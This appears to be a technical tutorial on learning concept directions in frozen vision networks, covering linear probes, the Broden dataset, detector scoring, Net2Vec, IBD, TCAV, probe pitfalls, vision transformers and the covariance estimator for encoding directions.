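# Finding concept directions in vision network features with learned decoders and linear probes

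## What a concept direction is and what it can tell you

A vision network turns an image into an answer, such as "kitchen" or "airport", by passing it through a series of layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. Nobody chooses what the numbers in the middle stand for. They result from training, and many have no obvious meaning when inspected one at a time. A concept direction is a vector that corresponds to something a person could point to in a photograph, such as sky, a wheel or fur. It has the same length as the list of numbers the network uses to describe one small region of an image. Researchers can use these vectors to check what a network has learned, explain individual predictions, and sometimes stop a network from relying on a feature it should ignore.

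All of this work uses a frozen network, meaning that its weights stay fixed after training. The analyst runs images through the network, records the output of one layer, and trains a decoder or linear probe on those recordings.

### Feature maps and patch embeddings

A feature map is the output of one layer for one image. Most of this research studies convolutional networks, where the map roughly keeps the image's spatial layout as a grid of H by W positions with D numbers at each. ResNet18, a small and widely used image classifier, produces a 7 by 7 by 512 map at its last convolutional layer for a standard 224 by 224 pixel image, which gives 49 positions and 25,088 numbers in total.

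The 512 numbers at one position p form a patch embedding, written x_p. The embedding in the top left corner corresponds roughly to the top left 32 by 32 pixels, though it also depends on pixels well beyond that square. A thousand images give 49,000 patch embeddings, and the methods in this field treat them all as points in one 512-dimensional space, regardless of image or position. Each of the 512 coordinates is the output of one unit, or neuron, of the layer.

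Multiplying a vector w of 512 weights with a patch embedding x_p, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives a single number, the inner product w·x_p. Doing this at all 49 positions gives a 7 by 7 grid of numbers. This operation is a 1 by 1 convolution, because it applies the same weights at every position and its window covers one position at a time. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, applied many candidate vectors at once this way, so that I vectors turn a 7 by 7 by 512 map into a 7 by 7 by I one. If w matches the concept "sky", the high numbers in its grid mark the part of the picture with sky in it. The grid is coarse, so researchers enlarge it by interpolation to lay it over the photograph.

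### Linear probes and concept detectors

The most direct way to get a useful w is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier fitted to the features of a frozen network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because they can be placed at many points in a network and take readings without altering what they measure. In practice, this means blocking the training signal from the network so that it adjusts only the probe's weights. Fitting a probe with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

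For a single concept the probe needs only one weight vector and one threshold b. Its output for a patch is

y_p = σ(w·x_p − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If b is 1.2, a patch with w·x_p = 3.2 gets σ(2), about 0.88, and a patch with w·x_p = 0.2 gets σ(−1), about 0.27. The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·x_p exceeds b, so the threshold divides the 512-dimensional space in two along a flat boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points into the side that counts as "concept present". A probe used this way is a concept detector, and its weight vector w is the concept's decoding direction, which some papers call a filter.

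### Why a direction might be the right object

The search for concept directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents a concept as a direction in its feature space. When a patch contains more of the concept, its embedding would move along one fixed vector s, whatever else the patch contains. A linear detector is the natural tool for finding a concept represented this way, but no choice of its weight vector w will detect the concept cleanly if the hypothesis fails badly.

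Early evidence came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Earlier work had interpreted single units by collecting the images that activated each one most. Szegedy's group did this for both single units and random directions, which are random weighted mixtures of units, in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Both methods found images that visibly belonged together, such as digits sharing a particular stroke. The group concluded that the space of unit activations as a whole contains the meaning, and that individual units have no special status.

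The first half of that conclusion has held up better than the second. The comparison relied on looking at top-scoring images, which show only the extreme end of what a direction responds to. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran a stricter test. They took the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and counted how many distinct labelled concepts matched some unit. When they rotated the whole space at random and counted again along the new axes, the count fell by 80 percent. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it, so the drop means that interpretable directions are rare. But the units are not necessarily the best directions available. Bau's group noted that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

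Another problem with single units is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives this as a main reason for preferring directions. One explanation is that networks spread each concept over many neurons, in which case the right weighted combination of those neurons can recover it.

Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe after each of the 16 residual blocks of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, to predict the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, rising only once, by 0.01. A later layer cannot hold more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. The error falls because the network changes the form of that information, which a linear classifier mostly cannot use after the first block but can use after the last.

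These probes predicted the network's own output classes, which training pushes towards linear separability in the top layer, so the result carries over to concepts like "wheel" only by analogy. Alain and Bengio also found that the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognition network cut the probe error from 8 percent to 2 percent. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the network learned to represent it that way, let alone that later layers use it.

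There are also doubts about the hypothesis itself. A network may need to represent more concepts than its space has perpendicular directions, and then the directions interfere with one another. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that networks handle this interference with their nonlinear steps, and that scaling up the activations of one layer can switch neurons in later layers on or off. So a direction may describe a concept well over some range of activations and poorly beyond it. It seems safest to treat the hypothesis as an approximation and check it for each concept.

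### Where the concept is, and what it does

People may use concept directions to answer either of two questions, and each requires a different vector. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) bases its method, EDDP, on this distinction.

The decoding direction w locates a concept in the image, using the 7 by 7 map described above. Even an accurate map of sky doesn't show whether sky affects the network's classification of the image as "beach".

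To find out how the prediction changes when there is more of the concept, the analyst needs the encoding direction s, the vector along which a patch embedding moves as the concept becomes more present. The analyst then adds a multiple of s to the patch embeddings, runs the remaining layers on the altered feature map, and compares the new class probabilities with the old ones.

The decoding direction w generally differs from the concept's encoding direction because w must also cancel out unrelated variation in the features. A later section gives the formula that connects them. The difference can be large in practice. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas trained a small network to tell chess bishops, knights and rooks apart, after stamping the word "rook" on half of the rook images in the training set. On test images that all carried the stamp, the network labelled every piece a rook and scored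 34 percent. They then removed the stamp's contribution from the patch embeddings wherever a detector found it. Removing it along the learned encoding direction raised accuracy to 65 percent, while removing it along the decoding direction did not change accuracy. This contrast matches the theory, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because the whole dataset had only 210 images.

The terms "encoding" and "decoding" are swapped here relative to their use in sparse autoencoders, a popular family of unlabelled methods that a later section compares with this one. An autoencoder has an "encoder", which turns a feature vector into a list of concept strengths, and a "decoder", which rebuilds the feature vector from that list. The encoder reads concepts out of the features, so its weights correspond to *decoding* directions here, and the decoder's weights correspond to *encoding* directions.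 The terms are swapped because here the vision network encodes the concept and the analyst decodes it.

### Broden, and how to score a detector

Researchers need a concept dataset to learn directions or to find out what an unnamed direction stands for. A concept dataset is a collection of images, with or without labels, to run through the network. The usual choice is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has about 63,000 images and labels for 1,197 concepts in six categories.

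| Category | Classes | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Color | 11 | 59,250 |

(The classes add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear in more than one category.)

Most labels outline the concept pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels cover the full image. A pixel can carry several labels at once. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a later account of the dataset, says each label needs at least 10 samples, so the rarer labels have little data. Human annotators drew most of the outlines, but a program assigned the colors. A direction that tracks a sensible concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it.

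Three scores appear throughout this literature. As an example, suppose an image has 49 patches, 10 of which contain sky. If a detector marks 8 patches as sky and 6 of those are right, it has made 2 false alarms and missed 4 sky patches.

- Precision is the share of marked patches that are right: 6/8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of true sky patches that the detector found: 6/10 = 0.60.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the patches in both sets by the patches in either: 6/(6 + 2 + 4) = 0.50.

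Accuracy would be misleading here because most patches contain no sky. The detector gets 43 of 49 patches right, or 88 percent, but a detector that never marked anything would get 80 percent. IoU doesn't count patches that are correctly left unmarked. It also can't exceed the lower of precision and recall, so it is low if the detector misses many sky patches or if many of the patches it marks contain no sky.

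Researchers compute IoU over a whole dataset by adding up the overlaps and the unions across images before dividing. They enlarge the coarse map to the size of the labelled outline and compare the two pixel by pixel, so even a very good detector scores lower around the edges of objects and on anything thin. This partly explains why the accepted cut-off is so low. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04, and the EDDP experiments use the same cut-off to call a detector interpretable. A detector with precision and recall of 8 percent each would qualify. Bau's group found that moving the cut-off changes how many units qualify but leaves the ranking of networks stable, so the counts are more useful for comparing methods than for showing that any one detector is good.

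### Which layer to study

Most of this work uses the last layer whose output is still a grid, which Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) define as the last convolutional or pooling layer before the network flattens its features into a single vector. Features near the network's output are the easiest to separate linearly, as the ResNet-50 probes showed for classes. The concepts there are also closer to what people want to ask about. In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found mainly colors and textures in the first two convolutional layers and more objects and parts in the fifth.

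The last layer is also convenient for studying predictions, because little of the network remains above it. ResNet18 averages its 49 patch embeddings and applies one linear layer, with a weight vector w_c for each class c. Adding a·s to every patch embedding therefore changes the score of class c by exactly a(w_c·s), before the scores become probabilities.

The drawback of later layers is their lower resolution. ResNet-50's early blocks produce 28 by 28 grids, while its last ones produce 7 by 7 grids, where a street lamp may take up a fraction of one cell. Earlier layers might be better for studying textures or fine outlines. The EDDP results offer little guidance on those layers, because the experiments on its five large image classifiers all used the last convolutional layer.

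## Training a concept detector from labelled images

Suppose an analyst has photographs with the sky outlined and wants a direction w and a threshold b that detect sky in a frozen network's feature maps. With these labels, this is an ordinary classification problem with a few hundred weights, which are quick to fit. The result depends mostly on which patches go into the training set. Finding out what the trained detector responds to is harder than fitting it.

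### From outlines to training patches

The analyst first picks a layer, usually the last convolutional one, though the best depth varies by concept. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained probes at several depths of a ResNet18. Accuracy for "snake" kept rising with depth. For a more texture-like concept, an abrupt change from fine detail to a smooth region, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers and then fell. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found that probes for colors did well at every depth, while probes for objects improved in higher layers. Fitting a probe takes little compute, so it makes sense to try several layers.

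The outlines have the resolution of the photograph, so the analyst must shrink them to the 7 by 7 grid. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) used nearest-neighbour sampling, which gives each cell the labels of one pixel inside it. If a cell is 32 pixels wide and a lamp post is 8 pixels wide, the cell is labelled "lamp post" only if the post covers the sampled pixel, so labels for thin things are noisy. Because a cell can have several labels, Zhou's group trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each concept.

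Cells labelled with the concept are the positives, and the rest are candidate negatives. But a cell without the label may still contain the concept, because Broden combines collections that different people annotated for different purposes. *Which Direction to Choose?* (Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2025) took negatives only from patches labelled with another concept in the same category. A "wood" detector then trains against patches labelled as glass or fabric, and never against wooden patches whose material nobody recorded.

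Most concepts are rare, so the negatives far outnumber the positives and bias the detector towards predicting that the concept is absent. The analyst can correct for this by giving each positive more weight in the loss or by discarding most of the negatives.

### Fitting the weights

Let t_p be 1 if patch p contains the concept and 0 if not, and let y_p = σ(w·x_p − b) be the detector's output. The logistic loss over N patches, also called binary cross-entropy, is

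L = −(1/N) Σ_p [ t_p log y_p + (1 − t_p) log(1 − y_p) ].

A confident wrong answer is expensive. For a sky patch, an output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and an output of 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient has a simple form:

∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σ_p (y_p − t_p) x_p and ∂L/∂b = −(1/N) Σ_p (y_p − t_p).

Each patch contributes to the gradient with respect to w in proportion to its error, y_p − t_p. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this gradient, which moves w towards positive patches that the detector scores too low and away from negative patches that it scores too high.

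Take four patches with two numbers each, starting values w = (0, 0) and b = 0, and a step size of 1. Every output starts at 0.5, so the errors are −0.5 for the two sky patches and +0.5 for the other two. The gradient for w is

¼ [ −0.5(2, 0) − 0.5(4, 2) + 0.5(0, 0) + 0.5(2, 2) ] = (−0.5, 0).

The errors sum to zero, so b stays at 0, and the update gives w = (0.5, 0). The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

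| Patch | Embedding | Label | Output at start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | sky | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| B | (4, 2) | sky | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| C | (0, 0) | no sky | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| D | (2, 2) | no sky | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

After one update, the detector wrongly classifies D as sky. D now has the largest error, so it contributes most to the second update, which gives w = (0.39, −0.31) and b = 0.21. With these values, the detector's outputs for all four patches are on the correct side of 0.5.

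The second weight has become negative even though the second coordinate averages 1 in both groups and carries no information about sky by itself. This is because the two coordinates rise together from A to B and from C to D for reasons unrelated to sky, and subtracting one from the other cancels this shared variation. The average difference between sky and non-sky patches is (2, 0), so in this example the best direction for detecting sky differs from the direction in which sky patches are displaced.

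### Setting the threshold and testing

Discarding negatives shifts the best cut-off away from the natural choice, an output of 0.5. If real images have 20 negative patches for each positive one and the training set has only 2, the detector overestimates the odds of sky tenfold. Adding ln 10, about 2.3, to b corrects this. The correction is valid only if the analyst discarded negatives at random. Otherwise, it is better to choose b by maximising IoU or the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on a separate set of images.

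The final test needs images that were not used for training or for choosing b. The data should be split by image, because neighbouring patches in a photograph depend on overlapping parts of it, and a random split by patch would put near-copies on both sides. Even a split by image tests the detector only on images from the same source. Konz and colleagues first tried the Broden dataset for their concepts but dropped it because the probes did not generalise well to arbitrary ImageNet images.

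### Why regularisation matters

A straight line can separate the four patches above perfectly. With w = (k, −k) and b = k, the score w·x − b is k for both sky patches and −k for the other two, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−k)). This is 0.31 for k = 1, 0.007 for k = 5 and 0.00005 for k = 10. The loss keeps falling as k increases but never reaches zero, so no finite weights minimize it, and the weights grow for as long as training continues.

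When gradient descent is run on separable data, the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. In the example, this is the direction of (1, −1). *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) points out that other optimisers can converge to a different direction. Training with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, gave weights with a clearly different distribution. So two analysts who fit the same data with the same convex loss but different optimisers could report different concept directions.

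Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, most often (λ/2)‖w‖², which gives the combined loss a single finite minimum. The penalty's strength, λ, also affects the direction of w. For the four patches, λ = 0.01 gives w ≈ (3.0, −2.5), close to the maximum-margin direction, while λ = 1 gives w ≈ (0.35, −0.07), close to the difference between the class averages. With a weak penalty, the direction depends mainly on a few patches near the boundary, while a strong penalty stops the detector from cancelling unrelated variation. The usual remedy is to try several values of λ and keep the one that does best on held-out images.

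Penalising the absolute values of the weights instead pushes many of them to exactly zero, which makes a direction easier to inspect. It may also reduce accuracy. Konz and colleagues forced sparsity more directly, by keeping only the largest weights midway through training, and these probes detected both of the concepts they tested much less well than probes that kept all their weights.

A linear probe can usually separate its training images perfectly when there are few of them. If the space has at least n − 1 dimensions, a flat boundary can split any n points in general position, whatever their labels. A probe with 25,088 weights and 100 training images can therefore fit even random labels without error, so its training accuracy doesn't show whether it has learned the concept.

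### Net2Vec, IBD and TCAV

Three methods from about the same time set up the training problem differently.

| | Net2Vec | IBD | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Outlines | Outlines | Whole images |
| Input to the classifier | On/off value of each filter at one position | Patch embedding | Flattened feature map |
| Negatives | Other positions in images that contain the concept | Other patches, with emphasis on hard ones | Random images |
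| Weights for a 7 by 7 by 512 map | 512 | 512 | 25,088 |

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, wanted to know whether single filters are enough to represent a concept. ("Filter" here means one unit of the layer, applied at every position.) They mainly studied AlexNet, using the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines. For each filter k they set a cut-off T_k that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. The single-filter detector marks those positions, and Fong and Vedaldi chose the best filter for each concept on training images. The combined detector learns a weight for every filter:

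M_p = σ( Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k,p > T_k] ),

where A_k,p is the activation of filter k at position p and the bracket is 1 if it exceeds the cut-off and 0 otherwise. Position p counts as "concept present" if M_p exceeds 0.5. The training loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_x Σ_p [ α t_p log M_p + (1 − α)(1 − t_p) log(1 − M_p) ],

summed over N images x and their positions p. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the logarithms, but the text calls it a binary cross-entropy.) The class weight α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If the concept covers 5 percent, α is 0.95, so each positive position counts 19 times as much as a negative one and the two groups have equal total weight.

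Fong and Vedaldi also trained image-level classifiers on activations averaged over all positions, drawing images with and without the concept equally often. Combinations usually did at least as well as the best single filter on held-out images:

| Concepts for which the combination matched or beat the best filter | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation (IoU) | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
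| Classification (accuracy) | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The gain was large for some concepts, up to fourfold for colors. Most of it required only some of the layer's filters. In conv5, segmentation performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

Fong and Vedaldi trace the failures of combinations to the training data. The concepts for which combinations lost mostly had between 10 and 100 training images, or covered less than 1 percent of the image on average. Of the 133 classification failures in conv5, 103 had at most 20 positive examples. This is overfitting, and more data or stronger regularisation might have prevented some of it. The falling percentages in the segmentation row therefore don't necessarily mean that deeper layers give more concepts a filter of their own.

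The detectors were trained and scored only on images that contain the concept, so the segmentation scores don't reflect false detections in images without it. For example, a sky detector's score wouldn't drop if it marked the white ceiling of a windowless kitchen as sky.

In IBD, Zhou and colleagues trained concept detectors on the patch embeddings without first turning them into on/off values. They kept the Broden objects and parts that had at least 10 images each, which left 660 concepts in about 30,000 images. They fixed the ratio of positives to negatives at 1 to 20 and ran five rounds of hard negative mining.

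Hard negative mining selects the negatives that a detector is most likely to mistake for the concept. Most negatives are easy to reject. A sky detector soon learns to reject carpet, and more carpet examples then change it very little because the error y_p − t_p is already near zero. After a first fit, the analyst runs the detector over the unused negatives, adds the highest-scoring ones to the training set, and fits again. For sky, these might be lakes, white walls and snow. Each round adds more examples of the kind the detector still gets wrong. Labelling errors can undermine the method, because a patch of sky that the annotators missed will look like a very hard negative.

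Zhou's group tested the detectors on held-out Broden images using mean average precision, which summarises each detector's precision over all thresholds and averages the result over concepts. The score was 0.63 for AlexNet, 0.69 for VGG16, 0.78 for ResNet18 and 0.80 for ResNet50, all trained on scene photographs. The length of each weight vector depends on details of its training, so the group subtracted a mean and rescaled the vectors to length 1 before using them to explain predictions.

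TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues, needs no outlines. The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to tell the feature maps of the two sets apart. The classifier's weight vector is the concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim's group used to measure how sensitive a class score is to the concept. In one of their experiments, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. People can therefore test concepts that no dataset covers, which has made CAVs popular.

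Kim and colleagues flattened the whole feature map into one vector, which makes the problem less constrained. The classifier has a separate weight for each unit at each position, so it must learn about stripes in the top left corner separately from stripes in the centre. With 30 positive images, it has far too few examples for perfect separation to be evidence that it has learned the concept.

The choice of negatives also helps determine what the vector represents. A "striped" CAV trained against random photographs can reflect anything that striped objects have in common. Kim's group therefore also trained relative CAVs, for example using dotted and meshed textures as the negatives for stripes.

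Training on image-level labels can also make a concept's direction more similar to those of things that appear with it. Fong and Vedaldi compared the weight vectors of different concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. When they trained the vectors on outlines, the nearest to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73), which look like dogs. When they trained them on whole images, the nearest were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65), which appear in the same pictures as dogs.

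### Does high accuracy mean the probe found the concept?

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this directly and found that the answer is no. They used a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 Broden objects, each appearing in at least 150 images and covering at least 1 percent of the image area. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each. The probes used flattened activations, as in TCAV, and no regularisation.

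The main experiment trains a probe without any images of the concept. For "horse", an ordinary probe was first trained and run on new images without horses until it had produced 50 false positives. A second probe was then trained with these 50 images as its positives and the first probe's negatives as its negatives. Across 148 objects, probes trained on false positives averaged 74 percent accuracy when tested with real images of the object, against 81 percent for ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The weight vectors of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in the same rooms.

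The accuracy result is strong evidence that a probe can score well without having learned the concept. The similarity between the two probes is harder to interpret. The design creates some of it, because both probes train against the same 50 negatives and the first probe selects the second one's positives. False positives can also share real features with the concept. Those of the "dog" probe seem to have shared features of living animals, which almost any dog detector would respond to. So the experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from background.

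Other checks do suggest that the probes respond to the background. Synthetic images optimised to activate the "car" probe contained road and vegetation. Maps of the "building" probe's output often showed high values in an upper corner of the photograph, and Lysnæs-Larsen's group suspect that the probe checks for sky as a sign that the scene is outdoors. When they removed the component of the "car" vector that it shared with its false-positive counterpart, the road and vegetation became much less prominent.

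The group proposes three kinds of measurement to use alongside accuracy.

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones without the concept. A horse probe that relies on pasture should fail here.
- The segmentation score splits the probe's output into contributions from each position, w_p·x_p − b/(HW), where w_p holds the weights for position p. It is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the concept's outline.
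- Augmentation robustness is 1 minus the average of |w·Δ|/‖Δ‖, where w has length 1 and Δ is the change in the features when someone flips the image, removes its color, adds noise or replaces its background.

They compared five ways of obtaining w. The classifier probe is the ordinary one. The pattern probe uses the difference between class averages, and the segmentation probe learns to reproduce the outline on the grid. The mixed probe averages the classifier and segmentation vectors, while the joint probe minimises a weighted sum of their losses. Each probe has two versions, one with separate weights for each position and one with weights shared across positions. Each cell below gives the result for separate weights first, then for shared weights.

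| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 / 0.848 | 0.551 / 0.571 | 0.161 / 0.186 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Pattern | 0.804 / 0.823 | 0.535 / 0.539 | 0.143 / 0.155 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 / 0.728 | 0.590 / 0.607 | 0.231 / 0.225 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
| Mixed | 0.831 / 0.848 | 0.571 / 0.586 | 0.193 / 0.205 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
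| Joint | 0.815 / 0.821 | 0.544 / 0.547 | 0.147 / 0.152 | 0.961 / 0.956 |

The segmentation probe has the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest hard accuracy, so anyone choosing by ordinary accuracy would have rejected the probe that depends least on background. Sharing weights across positions raised both accuracies for every probe, with 1/49 as many weights on a 7 by 7 grid. However, the segmentation probe's segmentation score fell slightly, and the joint probe became less robust to a new background.

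Hard accuracy is low for all ten probes. The best value is 0.607, where guessing gives 0.5. Part of the drop may come from the network, since a horse pasted onto an unrelated photograph is an odd image and may produce odd features. A random direction would score about 0.995 on robustness, because in 25,088 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any given change. A high robustness score therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the concept. Hard accuracy and the segmentation score seem more useful, though the segmentation score also depends on how much of the image the concept fills.

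The classifier and segmentation probes kept improving as the training set grew from 10 to 250 examples, but the pattern probe's accuracy did not. In several late layers, the "dog" direction had no special effect on the network's dog classes, which the group attributes to poor alignment with the concept, not poor separability. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone therefore looks risky.

These results favour training on patches labelled from object outlines when outlines are available. A patch embedding still depends on pixels outside the patch, so a car detector can respond to nearby road. But the road patches next to the car are negatives in the training set, and hard negative mining will select them if the detector marks them as car.

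### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one vector, called a token, for each. Its layers mix information between tokens through a step called attention. The training procedure is the same when tokens replace patch embeddings.

Kaltampanidis and colleagues applied IBD's method to two frozen transformers trained without labels. DINO was trained to produce matching outputs for different views of an image, and MAE to fill in hidden patches. They capped the negatives at 20 per positive, then ran five rounds of hard negative mining with two negatives per positive. They left out Broden's color labels.

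The last block of a transformer produces several vectors for each patch: the query, key and value that attention computes, and the tokens before and after the feed-forward step. The keys gave the highest accuracy for both networks, at 0.721, although the block's final output is the obvious choice. DINO's keys had an F1 score of 0.684. With MAE, the final output had the best F1 score, 0.645, about 0.01 above the keys.

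All of these scores are balanced, meaning they treat positives and negatives as equally common. This inflates precision when positives are rarer than negatives. DINO's final output reached a balanced precision of 0.899, but with 20 negatives for each positive, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 0.31.

The group also tried cosine similarity, which is common in unsupervised work on transformers. They marked a patch when its similarity to the average positive token exceeded a cut-off. The best accuracies were 0.574 for DINO and 0.622 for MAE, well below those of the linear probes. The comparison is not quite even, because the group trained the cosine detectors on at most 500 images per concept and did not centre the features first.

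The choice of input can matter more than the choice of classifier. Linear probes on MAE's class token, a single vector meant to represent the whole image, had close to chance accuracy on ImageNet classes, even though MAE's patch tokens did about as well as DINO's on Broden. Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* that standard linear probing can underestimate networks whose training favours local information.

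Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, searched more widely, with nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 image classification datasets. Probes worked best inside the feed-forward step, just after its nonlinearity, for 64.8 percent of the 270 pairs of network and dataset. The block's output, the standard choice, was best for 5.9 percent. Always probing after the nonlinearity in the last block beat the standard choice in 63.7 percent of pairs, with average gains of 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points for the four networks of 307 million parameters. The vectors there are usually longer than the block's output, so some of the gain may come from having more weights to fit. The probes also classified whole images from averaged tokens, so the ranking may not hold for detecting concepts in single patches.

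Detectors trained on a vision transformer may also locate concepts poorly, because attention lets any token carry information about distant parts of the image. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) applied a method that decomposes features into named concepts to both convolutional networks and a vision transformer. On the convolutional networks, the concept maps marked the right object parts. On the transformer, they were diffuse and often fell on the background, and the map for "large ears" covered the whole head. This may be partly because the method does not train on outlines. Kaltampanidis and colleagues did use outlines to train detectors on DINO's keys, and those detectors had their highest F1 score, 0.817, on object parts.

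## Estimating the direction along which the network writes a concept

In the four-patch example of the previous section, the sky patches differed from the others on average only in the first coordinate, but the detector that best separated them had weights proportional to (1, −1). Adding that weight vector to a patch would change the second coordinate as well as the amount of sky. To learn how the network responds to more sky, an analyst therefore needs a separate estimate of the encoding direction s.

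### Why a good filter points away from the concept

The usual model splits a patch embedding into a part that depends on the concept and a part that does not:

x_p = α_p s + β_p d.

The signal value α_p is the amount of the concept in patch p. The vector d is the direction of a distractor, such as overall brightness, whose strength β_p varies between patches independently of α_p. The four patches fit this model exactly with s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). The signal value α_p is 2 for the sky patches A and B and 0 for C and D. The distractor's strength β_p is 0 for A and C and 2 for B and D.

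A filter w turns a patch into the number w·x_p = α_p(w·s) + β_p(w·d). This equals the signal value α_p for every patch only if w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, and in two dimensions only w = (1, −1) meets both conditions. This w is at a 45-degree angle to s, a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Since (1, −1) equals 2s − d, moving a patch one step along w adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of the distractor. If the network's prediction then changes, either the added concept or the removed distractor could be the cause.

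*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show that the distractor d largely determines the filter's direction. The filter must stay perpendicular to d, so it has to turn when d changes, whereas it can compensate for a change in s by changing its length or sign. With d = (10, 1), the right filter is (1, −10), whose cosine with s is only 0.10. The analyst therefore can't determine s from the weights alone and has to estimate it from the data.

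The idea comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who used a classifier's largest weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue, because large weights can fall on channels that do not record the brain process. In one of their examples, two conditions differ only in channel 1. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier still gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, because this cancels noise that the channels share and raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition to 0.92.

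If the only disturbance is noise of equal strength in every direction, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the best filter points along s. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much structured variation the features contain. Kindermans and colleagues tested for such variation in VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers. For each neuron, they subtracted an estimate of the signal from the neuron's input and measured how well a linear readout could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. Subtracting estimates along the neuron's own weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but did little better than using random directions in the later layers. Directions estimated with the formula below removed much more. The experiment tested the network's own neurons rather than concept detectors, but it suggests that structured distractors are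 common in the later layers.

### The covariance estimator

Suppose the filter is right, so that its output z_p = w·x_p equals α_p. Then

cov[x, z] = cov[αs + βd, α] = s var[α] + d cov[β, α] = s var[α],

because α and β are independent. Dividing by var[z], which equals var[α], gives the estimator

ŝ = cov[x, z] / var[z].

Each coordinate of ŝ is the slope of a regression line that predicts that coordinate of the embedding from the filter's output, z. For the four patches, z is 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its variance is 1. Its covariance is 1 with the first coordinate and 0 with the second, so ŝ = (1, 0), which is correct.

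Haufe and colleagues derived a matrix version for several filters at once. For a single filter w, the estimate ŝ is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The estimate and the filter share a direction only if multiplying by Σ leaves the direction of w unchanged, for example when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated, and there is little reason to expect uncorrelated features in a vision network.

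A trained filter rarely cancels the distractor completely. Let w·s = 1 and w·d = η, so that z = α + ηβ. Repeating the calculation gives

ŝ = (var[α] s + η var[β] d) / (var[α] + η² var[β]).

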